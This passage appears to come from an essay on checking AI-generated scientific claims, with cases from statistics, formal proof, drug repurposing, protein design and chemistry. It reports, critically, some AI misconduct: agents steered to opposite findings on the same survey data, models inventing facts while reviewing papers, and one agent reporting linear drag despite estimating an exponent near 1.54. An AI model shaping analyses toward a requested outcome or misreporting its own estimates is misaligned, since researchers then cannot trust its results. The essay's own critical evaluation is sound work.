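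A standard test of the same effect had given p = 0.007, but it tested only whether the signature is related to relapse at all. The null model tests whether the signature does better than other genes. Many genes are more active in tumours that grow quickly, so almost any dozen genes may contain some information about relapse. Nusrat and Nusrat therefore treat the signature as plausible but uncertain.

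The audit used the same data that Kosmos had analysed, an important weakness that Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge. If Kosmos found CDO1 by looking for genes with a high correlation, CDO1 would stand out from random genes in that dataset whether or not it predicted anything in other cells. About 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well, and probably few of them have much to do with radiation. The null model also treats genes as interchangeable, although genes in the same pathway tend to rise and fall together. Even a correlation that held in new data would not show that CDO1 causes the response.

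Data that the system has never seen provide a better check, and sometimes they already exist. Kosmos analysed gene activity in the brains of mice aged 6 to 28 months. It found that the genes for flippases became less active with age in a type of neuron that Alzheimer's disease affects early. Flippases help keep a particular lipid on the inside of the cell membrane. When the lipid appears on the outside, it signals microglia, the brain's immune cells, to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that microglia therefore remove these neurons.

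Mitchener and colleagues looked for the same decline in another group's mouse data and found a smaller one. Data from people with early Alzheimer's disease showed a similar trend. These results could have contradicted the prediction, so this check comes close to an experiment. However, all three datasets recorded gene activity. None showed the lipid on the outside of a neuron, or microglia engulfing one, so the proposed mechanism still needed a laboratory test.

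### Searching for ways a claim could fail

Anyone who analyses data has to decide which cases to include and which other factors to adjust for, and an agent can try many combinations in an hour. Fa and Culjak had two agents analyse the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006). The second found essentially no effect (p = 0.855).

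The two results conflict less than they seem to from the conclusions alone. The first agent's estimate amounts to −0.0045 points per nanomole, which lies within the second agent's 95% confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the effect that the first one found.

Fa and Culjak argue that an agent writing software can run each version and discard the ones that fail, so repeated attempts narrow the possibilities, whereas an agent that keeps reanalysing one dataset mostly accumulates more explanations that fit it. They propose that any agent that produces a claim should also try to refute it, by suggesting other explanations and running checks that should make the result disappear if it came from a biased sample, a measurement error or an arbitrary choice. Scientists have always known they should do this but preferred to spend the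 time on their next paper, whereas agents can attempt a refutation as easily as they run an analysis.

The chemist could try this with the twelve samples already measured. If grain size is the cause of the slow ions, the link between impurity and conductivity should disappear among samples with grains of similar size. If the link remains, the chemist can rule out grain size as the explanation without making new samples.

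An agent can also discredit claims that are true. The second vitamin D agent made a statistically significant association disappear by choosing a different analysis, and it could presumably do the same to many true associations. A failed check should therefore count against a claim only if the check was fair. It helps to choose the checks before seeing any results and to report all of them, including those the claim passed.

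Fa and Culjak point to POPPER, a system that designs tests that could falsify a hypothesis and combines their results in a way that limits false positives. It performed about as well as bioinformaticians with PhD-level training, in a fraction of the time. But it has only worked with existing databases, and it can still wrongly treat a statistical association as evidence that a DNA variant regulates a gene. Fa and Culjak conclude that agents' outputs in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until somebody tests them by experiment.

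### Simulation and known theory

A claim can also conflict with physics that nobody disputes, and the chemist can look for such a conflict on paper. Suppose the grains in the electrolyte are 10 micrometres (10,000 nanometres) across, the impurity layers between them are 10 nanometres thick, and the ions have to cross both. The resistance of a layer is proportional to its thickness divided by its conductivity, so

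resistance of impurity layer ÷ resistance of grain = (10 ÷ 10,000) × (conductivity of grain ÷ conductivity of impurity)

If the impurity conducts ten times worse than the grains, it adds only 1% to the resistance and cannot be the main reason the ions are slow. To double the resistance, it would have to conduct 1,000 times worse. A published value for the impurity's conductivity could therefore rule out the model's explanation in an afternoon. If the value is low enough, the chemist has learned only that the impurity could block the ions.

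Simulations extend such calculations to more complicated arrangements. The researcher supplies equations, material properties and a starting arrangement, and the computer calculates what follows. The chemist could simulate the same electrolyte with and without the impurity, changing nothing else, which is hard to do with real samples. But the simulation includes only what the researcher put into it. If the real samples have tiny cracks and the simulated ones do not, the simulated ions will move too easily, with or without the impurity.

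Neural networks now replace some conventional simulations, and they do not always obey the equations. Cornelio and colleagues describe physics-informed neural networks, which learn by minimizing a total error:

total error = λ₁ × mismatch with data + λ₂ × violation of the physical law + λ₃ × violation of the boundary conditions

The researchers choose the weights λ. The second term penalizes violations of the law but does not rule them out, so training may produce a network that fits the data more closely but slightly violates the law. Other designs build a law into the network's structure. Hamiltonian neural networks, for example, always conserve energy because their designers assumed that energy is conserved, so their results do not test that assumption.

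Two systems, AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert, use logic to compare a formula with a theory. A user gives AI-Descartes measurements, a list of axioms, and limits on how complicated the formula may be. One part of the system proposes formulas that fit the measurements, and a theorem prover compares them with the axioms. Each formula gets one score for how far its predictions are from the data and another for how far they are from those of a formula that follows from the axioms. A formula that happens to fit a few noisy measurements will often do badly on the second score.

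AI-Hilbert uses the data and the axioms at the same time, and it can produce a certificate that its formula follows from the axioms. A simple case shows how such a certificate works. Suppose a planet moves at speed v in a circle of radius r around a star of mass M, and takes time T to go round once. G is the gravitational constant. There are two axioms:

h₁ = v²r − GM = 0 (gravity holds the planet in its orbit)

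h₂ = vT − 2πr = 0 (the planet covers the circumference in time T)

The candidate formula is Kepler's third law for this orbit, q = GMT² − 4π²r³ = 0. The certificate is

q = −T² × h₁ + r(vT + 2πr) × h₂

Anyone can multiply out the right-hand side and confirm that it equals q, regardless of how the system found the multipliers. Since h₁ and h₂ are both zero, q must be zero too. The speed v cancels out, so comparing the formula with observations does not require measuring the planet's speed.

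AI-Hilbert works only with polynomials and some ratios of polynomials, and Cornelio and colleagues note that both it and AI-Descartes apply only to certain problems in the physical sciences. Theories in chemistry and biology are seldom precise enough to write down as a complete list of axioms. The axioms may also be wrong. An accurate formula for Mercury's orbit would have scored badly against Newton's theory because the theory was wrong. AI-Descartes can compare rival sets of axioms to see which agrees best with the data, but it can pick the right set only if someone has already proposed it.

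Agreement with a correct theory can mislead people too. In the 1920s the astronomer Walter Adams announced that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift, the change in colour that Einstein's theory predicts for light leaving a star. According to Cornelio and colleagues, both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed. The theory was right, but for decades critics used his mistake as evidence against it.

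### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematicians can check the argument itself, and a proof checker such as Lean does this by computer. The theorem and proof are written in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by the permitted rules. The kernel could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

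Some proofs are now too long to check except by computer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. The organization that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

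Philosophers have long debated whether relying on a computer in this way turns mathematics into an experimental science. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a program to check 1,834 cases. Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof depended on the empirical assumption that carefully written programs are reliable. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Duede and Davey side with Tyler Burge, who thought the program simply carried out the mathematicians' own reasoning faster. On Burge's view, Appel and Haken could rely on the program much as a mathematician relies on the memory of having proved an earlier step.

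Duede and Davey argue that this defence does not cover a language model, because nobody knows what procedure the model follows. If the model had a good record, that would give mathematicians only inductive grounds for believing its theorems. But if the model writes out a formal proof, they can run a checker whose procedure they do understand. They can then know the theorem is true, even if the model is opaque and the proof is too long to read.

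In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts of mathematical results by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. If the proofs had been written formally, the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

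Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with formal proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but worried about those without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he considered seven of them relevant and that only one had a formal proof.

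*Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, warns that a formal proof can pass the checker and still establish the wrong theorem. For example, a checker would accept a proof that "every even prime number greater than 10 is a perfect square", because there are no even primes greater than 10 and so no counterexamples. A mistake in a long chain of definitions can make an important-looking theorem just as empty. Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match what was intended, but doesn't have to read the proof.

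People did this check for OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and part of the problem is to prove that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI announced a proof on 26 October. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists then checked that the formal version, about a million lines of code, corresponded to the problem. They declared themselves satisfied on 10 November, although they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

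*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objects that OpenAI proved existence only in a weak sense. The official description of the problem excludes this kind of proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Running the checker again could not settle whether the theorem is the one the problem requires.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study by a team under Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, compares the two and shows, for example, that the Lean proof splits up an integral differently from the written proof and does not use a result that the written proof cites. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's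 approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the problem. If he is right, the theorem is safe, but the code does not guarantee the written argument, which mathematicians read to learn why the theorem is true.

### Why proof does not settle claims about the physical world

Physicists relied on Yang–Mills theory long before anyone proved that it existed, because its predictions match measurements extremely well. According to the article in Mint, Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, thinks the proof is unlikely to change how physicists work. The Columbia post mentions the simplest version of a theory called SU(5), which combines the same three forces into one but disagrees with experiment. A proof that this theory exists would be good mathematics, but the theory's predictions would still be wrong.

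A proof shows that a conclusion is true if its premises are. Mathematicians can agree on their axioms, but the chemist's calculation about the impurity also has premises about the sample, such as that the layers are 10 nanometres thick and that the ions cannot go around them. The chemist could write the calculation in Lean to verify that it contains no mistakes, but this would not make the premises more certain. If the chemist is 60% sure that all the premises are true, a valid proof justifies at least 60% confidence in the conclusion.

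Duede and Davey leave open whether transparent checkers could do for other sciences what they do for mathematics. For the electrolyte, such a checker would have to establish how thick the impurity layers are, which would require someone to examine a sample under a microscope.

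## What happened when AI proposals were tested in the laboratory

Laboratories have tested a growing number of AI proposals in this way. Researchers call the share that succeed the *hit rate*. A hit rate for similar proposals would let the chemist replace the assumed base rate of 10% with one based more on measurement. But the hit rate depends on who chose the proposals to test, what the laboratory compared them with and what it counted as a success, so the percentage means little without those details.

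### New uses for existing drugs

Liver fibrosis is a build-up of scar tissue that can lead to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, looked for drugs against it with Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses and plan experiments. His team asked how epigenomic changes contribute to fibrosis. Such changes switch genes on or off by altering the packaging and chemical marking of DNA, but not its sequence. Co-Scientist suggested testing drugs that block HDACs, DNMT1 or BRD4, three kinds of protein involved in these changes. For comparison, Peltz picked two other targets from the literature, EZH2 and SMARCA2/4. EZH2 looked promising because drugs that block it had already reduced fibrosis in mice.

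For the test described in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) grew human stem cells into organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, and added TGFβ, a signalling protein that causes scarring. They had engineered the cells so that those producing collagen, the main material of scars, glowed under a microscope. A dye showed whether a drug was killing cells.

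Drugs against two of Co-Scientist's three targets, HDAC and BRD4, blocked the scarring without harming the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, an HDAC inhibitor that US regulators have approved for cancer. All three BRD4 inhibitors the team tested worked, but they act on the same protein, so their results are closer to one success than to three. The drug against the third target, DNMT1, did not reduce scarring and was toxic to the cells. Neither of the drugs against Peltz's targets helped.

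This result favours Co-Scientist, but five targets are very few. If two of the five were going to work whoever picked them, assigning three of the five to Co-Scientist at random would give it both successes 30% of the time (in 3 of the 10 possible pairs). Co-Scientist was also compared with only one specialist, who chose drugs that were prominent in the fibrosis literature, according to Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026). Other specialists might have chosen differently. The team already knew, without help from Co-Scientist, of three drugs that prevent fibrosis, and these also worked in the same organoids.

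Google DeepMind also reports that vorinostat blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. This figure refers to changes in DNA accessibility, not to the amount of scar tissue. Guan and colleagues found that TGFβ changed how accessible the DNA was near 636 genes, and that vorinostat reduced this number by 91%. One of the drugs already known to work reduced it by 94%, and another prevented all of the changes. A BRD4 inhibitor reduced it by only 43% but still blocked scarring, so this measure is a poor guide to how well a drug works.

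Vorinostat had already reduced fibrosis in rodent experiments before Co-Scientist suggested it. Guan and colleagues cite those experiments, although they write that nobody had considered the drug as a treatment for liver fibrosis. They added each drug at the same time as the TGFβ, so they tested whether the drug prevents scarring, but patients usually have scars before treatment begins. The organoids also had no immune cells, which play an important part in liver disease. Many drugs that looked promising against fibrosis in earlier laboratory models later failed in clinical trials.

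Experts selected the three hypotheses from those ranked highest, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* paper that presents the system. Co-Scientist also proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that these suggestions looked potentially beneficial in experiments on cell lines, cancer cells that laboratories keep growing in dishes. A drug can kill such cells and still fail in patients, for example because the dose needed is poisonous. The researchers say that rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment would have to come next.

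Robin, a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten disease mechanisms and ranked them by having a language model compare them in pairs. The top-ranked mechanism concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that engulf and digest debris from the eye's light-sensing cells. The layer does this less well with age, and even less well in people with the disease. Robin then searched about 400 papers for drugs that might make the cells engulf more, proposed 30 and ranked those too.

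The researchers tested the top five on a line of human retinal cells. They fed the cells beads that light up once swallowed, instead of the debris Robin had suggested, because the beads were easier to get. A compound called Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, made the cells swallow more of them. This partly repeated known work, since Robin's literature search had found a paper showing the same effect in retinal cells from human donors.

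In a second round, the researchers tested ten more drugs that Robin had proposed based on the first results. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. Robin's analysis showed that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells. A human scientist analysed the same data and got 1.75-fold. Ghareeb and colleagues describe one difference in method, a correction for background light, but say the background was minimal. Both analyses showed an effect, but its size matters in deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial.

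Ripasudil also did better than Y-27632, which Ghareeb and colleagues present as a sign that Robin improves its proposals with feedback. But they tested each drug at the highest concentration they found in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 for Y-27632. Ripasudil may have done better partly because the cells received five times as much of it, and Ghareeb and colleagues accept that a definitive comparison needs other doses.

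It is also hard to say which drugs ripasudil outperformed. The two rounds covered 15 candidates, one of them a combination of two compounds, but the list of doses contains 21 compounds. The researchers did not test a comparable set of drugs chosen by specialists. They asked specialists to rank Robin's proposals, and on average 7.25 of the language model's top ten were also in the specialists' top ten. Specialists would therefore probably have picked many of the same drugs from Robin's list, but it is unknown which drugs they would have proposed themselves.

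Robin next suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells, to learn how ROCK inhibitors work. The activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, had tripled. The researchers ran this experiment with Y-27632 in the 2025 version of the work, so the result applies to ripasudil only if the two drugs act alike. They also did not know whether the change was specific to Y-27632 or would occur with anything that made the cells engulf more material.

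The version that *Nature* published in May 2026 has more evidence. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, mention tests in stem cells from human retinas, which resemble the cells in a patient's eye more closely than a long-established cell line does. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), adds a second successful drug, KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cells' daily rhythm.

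Some readers had called the original finding obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse said he took this as a compliment because it meant people believed the finding. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) notes that both *Nature* papers contain only biological data and mostly straightforward hypotheses, such as "this drug will work for that". Such claims suit laboratory testing because experiments on cells can contradict them within days. They are less demanding than the chemist's claim about why ions move slowly.

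### Proteins designed to a specification

A binder is a small protein that sticks to a chosen target protein, as many modern drugs do. Making one is a form of engineering in which a designer works out a shape that should fit the target, and a laboratory builds the design and measures it. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), the designer was one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Mythos Preview.

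Shanehsazzadeh, who works at Anthropic, chose 16 targets and wrote a prompt of about 16,000 words explaining how to run a design campaign. The prompt does not specify where on a target the binder should attach or what the binder should look like. Claude researched each target, installed publicly available design programs, generated candidates, and delivered a ranked list of 30 designs per target after 24 or 48 hours. Its computing budget was $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for 14 at once.

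Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Adaptyv fixed each design to a sensor and washed the target over it at rising concentrations. The signal grew if the target stuck. Twist produced the designs in human cells and ran a similar test. Neither firm knew which model had made a design or how Claude had ranked it, and neither saw the other's data. According to Twist's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*, the firm's part took less than three weeks, which is fast for a laboratory but far longer than the design work.

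One target clumped and gave no usable measurements. For the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound their targets, a hit rate of 27%. Claude had at least one success on 14 targets, though Shanehsazzadeh calls two of these marginal. Results ranged from 72 of 90 designs on a target called TREM2 to 3 of 90 on an artificial protein and none of 90 on a bacterial protein that binds the sugar maltose.

The firms agreed on 89% of the designs that both measured. Shanehsazzadeh resolved the disagreements with a rule written after the results were in. This is little cause for concern, because the rule added only 18 binders to the 336 that Adaptyv alone had counted.

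Six of the targets had already featured in open competitions, whose entries Adaptyv had measured in the same laboratory.

| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
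| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude's lead on the first four targets is too large to be chance, but the difference on the last two could easily be luck. The contest was also uneven, because the competitors included non-experts and had different budgets and rules, and Claude's reading list contained the results of four of the competitions. Shanehsazzadeh did not run a matched campaign with human experts and does not claim that Claude's designs are better than an expert's would be.

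For RBX1, the firm compared the best designs more fairly by measuring the competition's winning entry again on the same plate as Claude's. The usual measure of binding strength is the dissociation constant, the concentration of target at which half the binder is occupied, so a lower number means tighter binding. Claude's top-ranked design from one campaign had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 for the winner. The winner had measured 26 in the competition itself, which gives some idea of how much such measurements vary between plates. Anthropic has since reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, designed binders ten times tighter than the best competition entries on three targets.

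Comparisons with the rest of the field depend heavily on the targets. Anthropic estimates that 10% to 15% of designs typically bind, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders, and beat human experts*. *Nature*'s two drug systems have no such comparison figure. For protein design, *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports a 16% hit rate for Chai-2, a specialised model, on 52 targets. Chai-2 designed antibodies, a different kind of protein from Claude's, and none of its targets had a known antibody binder in the main public database of protein structures. Most of Claude's targets were well studied, and Adaptyv Bio says that Anthropic chose them from Adaptyv's earlier competitions, hackathons and benchmark.

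The firms tested every design Claude delivered, so the results also show how well it ranked them. In the three largest campaigns, 49% of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all designs. Claude based its ranking largely on programs that predict how two proteins fit together and score the confidence of each prediction, and the ranking did about as well as those scores alone.

The failures were hard to predict from the scores. Designs for the maltose-binding protein typically scored about 0.7, only slightly below the 0.72 of designs for VEGF-A, a growth factor to which 54 of 90 designs bound. Anyone relying on the computer checks would have expected both campaigns to go reasonably well. Shanehsazzadeh concludes that experimental screening is still the only way to learn which campaigns have succeeded.

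Claude also produced 150 designs for binding TNFα, an inflammatory protein that several approved drugs target, and 12 of them bound it. Several earlier design efforts had reported no binders for this protein. Eight of the 12 were variations on one shape, and the other four came from three other shapes, so Claude had found four distinct solutions.

These experiments showed only that the successful designs bind their targets. Nobody tested whether the designs block or activate those targets. Nobody determined the structure of a design attached to its target either, so how the two fit together is still a prediction.

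### Experiments that contradicted the plan

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected a system that generates hypotheses to laboratory robots. The system uses a method called inductive logic programming to find general rules, readable by a biologist, that fit about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the system produced 735 sets of rules, then used them with measurements of the cells' chemistry to generate 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then helped to design the experiments and translated the plans into instructions for the robots.

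The researchers tested hypotheses about five amino acids in the laboratory. Robots grew yeast under chemical stress, with and without the amino acid, and measured its growth rate. Arginine and caffeine together slowed growth more than their separate effects would suggest. Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to a compound called spermine, but it did not build up inside the cells as the system had predicted, so the system's explanation was probably wrong even though the interaction was real. The system also wrongly predicted that arginine would protect yeast against lithium.

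The system predicted that glutamate would protect yeast against formic acid, but the experiment did not support the proposed mechanism. The researchers fed the measurements back in, and a statistical model identified another compound, aminoadipate, that might explain resistance better. When they tested aminoadipate, growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each additional millimolar. The researchers say nobody had shown this before. The new experiment let them test the revised hypothesis without relying on the data that had suggested it.

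The system also keeps its negative results. When it later proposed that proline might help against formic acid, the researchers already had the relevant measurements from an earlier experiment that used proline as a control. Those data contradicted the idea, so the system gave it a lower priority without a new yeast experiment.

A chemistry project in late 2026 began with a more basic failure. Molecule.one connected Google's Gemini 4 Argon model to Maria, its own chemistry agent, which directs an automated laboratory. The company wanted a reaction that removes a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins the parts on either side with a carbon–carbon bond. Such a reaction would be useful for making drugs. According to RBC-Ukraine, work began on 2 October, and the two systems had an idea within three days. On 12 October they took half an hour to write a plan for 384 experiments, which chemists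 then checked and corrected.

The first experiments did not give the expected result, because most of them contained two ingredients that turned out to be incompatible. Gemini, Maria and the chemists who reviewed the plan had all missed this. However, one experiment without one of these ingredients worked. The chemists and the AI systems replaced that ingredient, changed the conditions and ran a new series, in which 37 of 96 attempts produced the compound they wanted.

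By 1 November the researchers had confirmed that the reaction works with a broad range of starting materials. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* gives the total time as 31 days and describes the result as a one-pot process, in which all the steps take place in the same vessel. The models made up facts while analysing papers, and the researchers think it is too early to give AI full control of experiments.

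In this project, expert review and model review missed the same problem, so more reviewers of either kind might not have helped. The experiment exposed the problem without anyone having to suspect it first. A trial run of a few reactions might also have exposed it, at less cost than the planned 384.

Earlier in 2026, Molecule.one worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms carbon–nitrogen bonds. The model proposed that mild oxidants similar to the compound TEMPO would increase the yield and reduce side products. R&D World reports that TEMPO did both in a large series of experiments, and that a cheaper related compound worked about as well. OpenAI says that people wrote the prompts that steered and graded the proposals, chose which ones to test, corrected some of the experimental plans, and independently validated the final result. Because people had selected the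 successful proposal for testing, its success is little evidence of the quality of the proposals they turned down.

### An enzyme system announced before anyone knew its function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The company's biologists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Scripps News reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most compelling. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme and filed a report for people to review.

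The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it had found a new gene-editing mechanism, and shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after. Anthropic's biologists had by then analysed and tested the finding. They described it as a previously uncharacterised system but had not established what the viral sequences do.

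Several claims of very different strength were therefore circulating together. Anyone with the database can check that the DNA pattern exists, but finding out whether the enzyme and the repeats work together as one system takes laboratory work on the molecules. Whether the system edits genes is a further question, and whether anyone could make it into a useful tool is another. Investors were apparently reacting to the prospect of a useful tool.

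Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's news release. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota also thought it deserved further investigation, but said the results were preliminary and did not demonstrate gene editing. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London saw a real shift in how much the agents had decided for themselves, since they had to judge what was interesting in the data. He added that most of the work of producing useful knowledge comes after finding an interesting pattern.

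There was also a dispute about who had found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described essentially the same finding, and that he had shared drafts of it with Claude on a private account. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately. He suggests that his material may somehow have reached the model in training, but thinks it more plausible that people gave the search more direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin likewise notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. If Mestre found the same system independently, that makes it more likely to be real and Anthropic's discovery less new. It would not show what the system does, and neither would settling who deserves the credit.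 (When companies should announce such results is a separate question.)

### From single cases to a success rate

Most of the samples in these cases are too small to combine into one estimate of the chance that an AI proposal will work. Two successes out of three, as in the liver study, are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The binder study is large enough to give a precise average for its own targets, but a scientist with a new target cannot assume that 27% of the designs will bind, because the rate ranged from 0% to 80% between targets and the computer scores did not identify the hard ones.

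Even where the counts are complete, the hit rate depends on what counts as one proposal. Claude succeeded on 93% of the targets and with 27% of the designs. If only Claude's highest-ranked design of each shape is counted, 25% succeeded. All three figures are correct, so an announcement can lead with whichever sounds best. The 96 attempts at Molecule.one, of which 37 succeeded, were all at one reaction, so they do not show that 39% of Gemini's chemistry ideas work. The 1,933 yeast hypotheses are a count of ideas, and most cannot be used to calculate a hit rate because nobody has tested them.

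Unpublished failures make AI proposals look more successful than they are. Suppose 100 teams each test five AI proposals, and each proposal has a 10% chance of success. On average, there will be 50 successes, and about 41 teams will have at least one. If only those 41 teams publish, readers will see 50 successes among about 205 proposals, a success rate of 24%, even though every published number is accurate. The published rate will be even higher if those teams also leave out their own failures.

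Developers were involved in nearly all the cases described here, and they have an obvious interest in publicising the ones that went well. Shanehsazzadeh guarded against part of this problem by reporting every design, including the 90 failures on the maltose-binding protein, and by releasing the data. Other companies could easily do the same. But complete reporting within a study cannot show how many other studies went unpublished. To make those visible, developers would have to register their laboratory tests before running them, as drug companies do with clinical trials.

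Of these studies, only the liver study put a specialist's proposals through the same test at the same time as the AI's. In a better comparison, several specialists and an AI system would each submit a list of drugs, some randomly chosen drugs would be added, and the laboratory would not know where each drug came from. The random drugs matter because some tests are easy to pass. If 20% of all drugs made retinal cells engulf more beads, three successes in 15 would be no better than chance.

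Such a comparison would have to be much larger than the liver study. If the AI system's true hit rate were 40% and the specialists' 20%, a laboratory would need to test about 80 proposals from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Adaptyv and Twist handled far more proteins than that within weeks. Testing that many drugs in organoids would take considerable effort; Guan and colleagues tested 25 in all.

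## What a passed or failed test establishes

A hit rate counts passed tests, but a claim can pass a test and still be false. Suppose the chemist removes the impurity from the electrolyte by heating the sample for longer, and it then conducts twice as well, as the language model predicted. Longer heating also makes the crystal grains grow, which leaves fewer boundaries for the ions to cross, so conductivity might have risen even if the impurity had never blocked the ions.

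The earlier calculation assumed that only 5% of false claims would pass this test. If 40% of them pass because the heating improves the sample in other ways, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 2. A pass then raises the chemist's confidence in the explanation from 10% to 18% instead of 64%.

### Right predictions from wrong laws

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, measured separately how well AI agents predicted outcomes and how well they identified the mechanism. Agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, received tables of observations from simulated worlds and had to work out the law behind them. Each of six kinds of world came in a familiar version and an altered one. In the altered gravity world, for example, the force weakens with distance r as 1/r^2.3 instead of 1/r^2. The variables had neutral names, so the agent was not told that it was dealing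 with gravity.

For moving objects, Chauhan ran each reported law forward and compared the result with a continuation of the motion that the agent had not seen, and with motion from new starting conditions:

error = √(average squared distance between predicted and true values) ÷ a fixed scale

A law passed if its error was no more than about 0.10 in both comparisons. A separate program checked whether the law had the same form as the true one over a fixed range of conditions. The grading program could read the answers from 20 runs.

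| | Right mechanism | Wrong mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the prediction test | 4 | 6 |
| Failed the prediction test | 3 | 7 |

Of the ten laws that predicted well, six had the wrong mechanism. The other four had the right mechanism, but two of them came from unaltered worlds, where an agent could have remembered the textbook law. In the altered worlds, agents got both the predictions and the mechanism right in only 2 of 18 runs.

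The clearest case is drag, the resistance that slows a moving object. Drag is proportional to speed in the familiar world and to speed raised to the power 1.6 in the altered world. All five agents in the altered world reported laws that passed the prediction test, but only one had the right mechanism. One agent estimated the exponent at about 1.54 but reported linear drag because that was simpler. The errors of this wrong law were 0.023 and 0.084, both within the limit.

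For example, suppose the two laws give the same drag at a speed of 1. Between speeds of 0.8 and 1.2 they differ by less than 15%, but at a speed of 4 the true drag is 2.3 times what the linear law gives. New data from the slow range would hardly distinguish them, even if the tester had carefully hidden it from the agent. Drag also brings objects towards rest, so different laws can predict similar paths. In an altered pendulum world, an agent reported a law that holds only for small swings. The law's errors were below 0.01, and only the comparison over a wider range of angles showed that it fails for larger swings.

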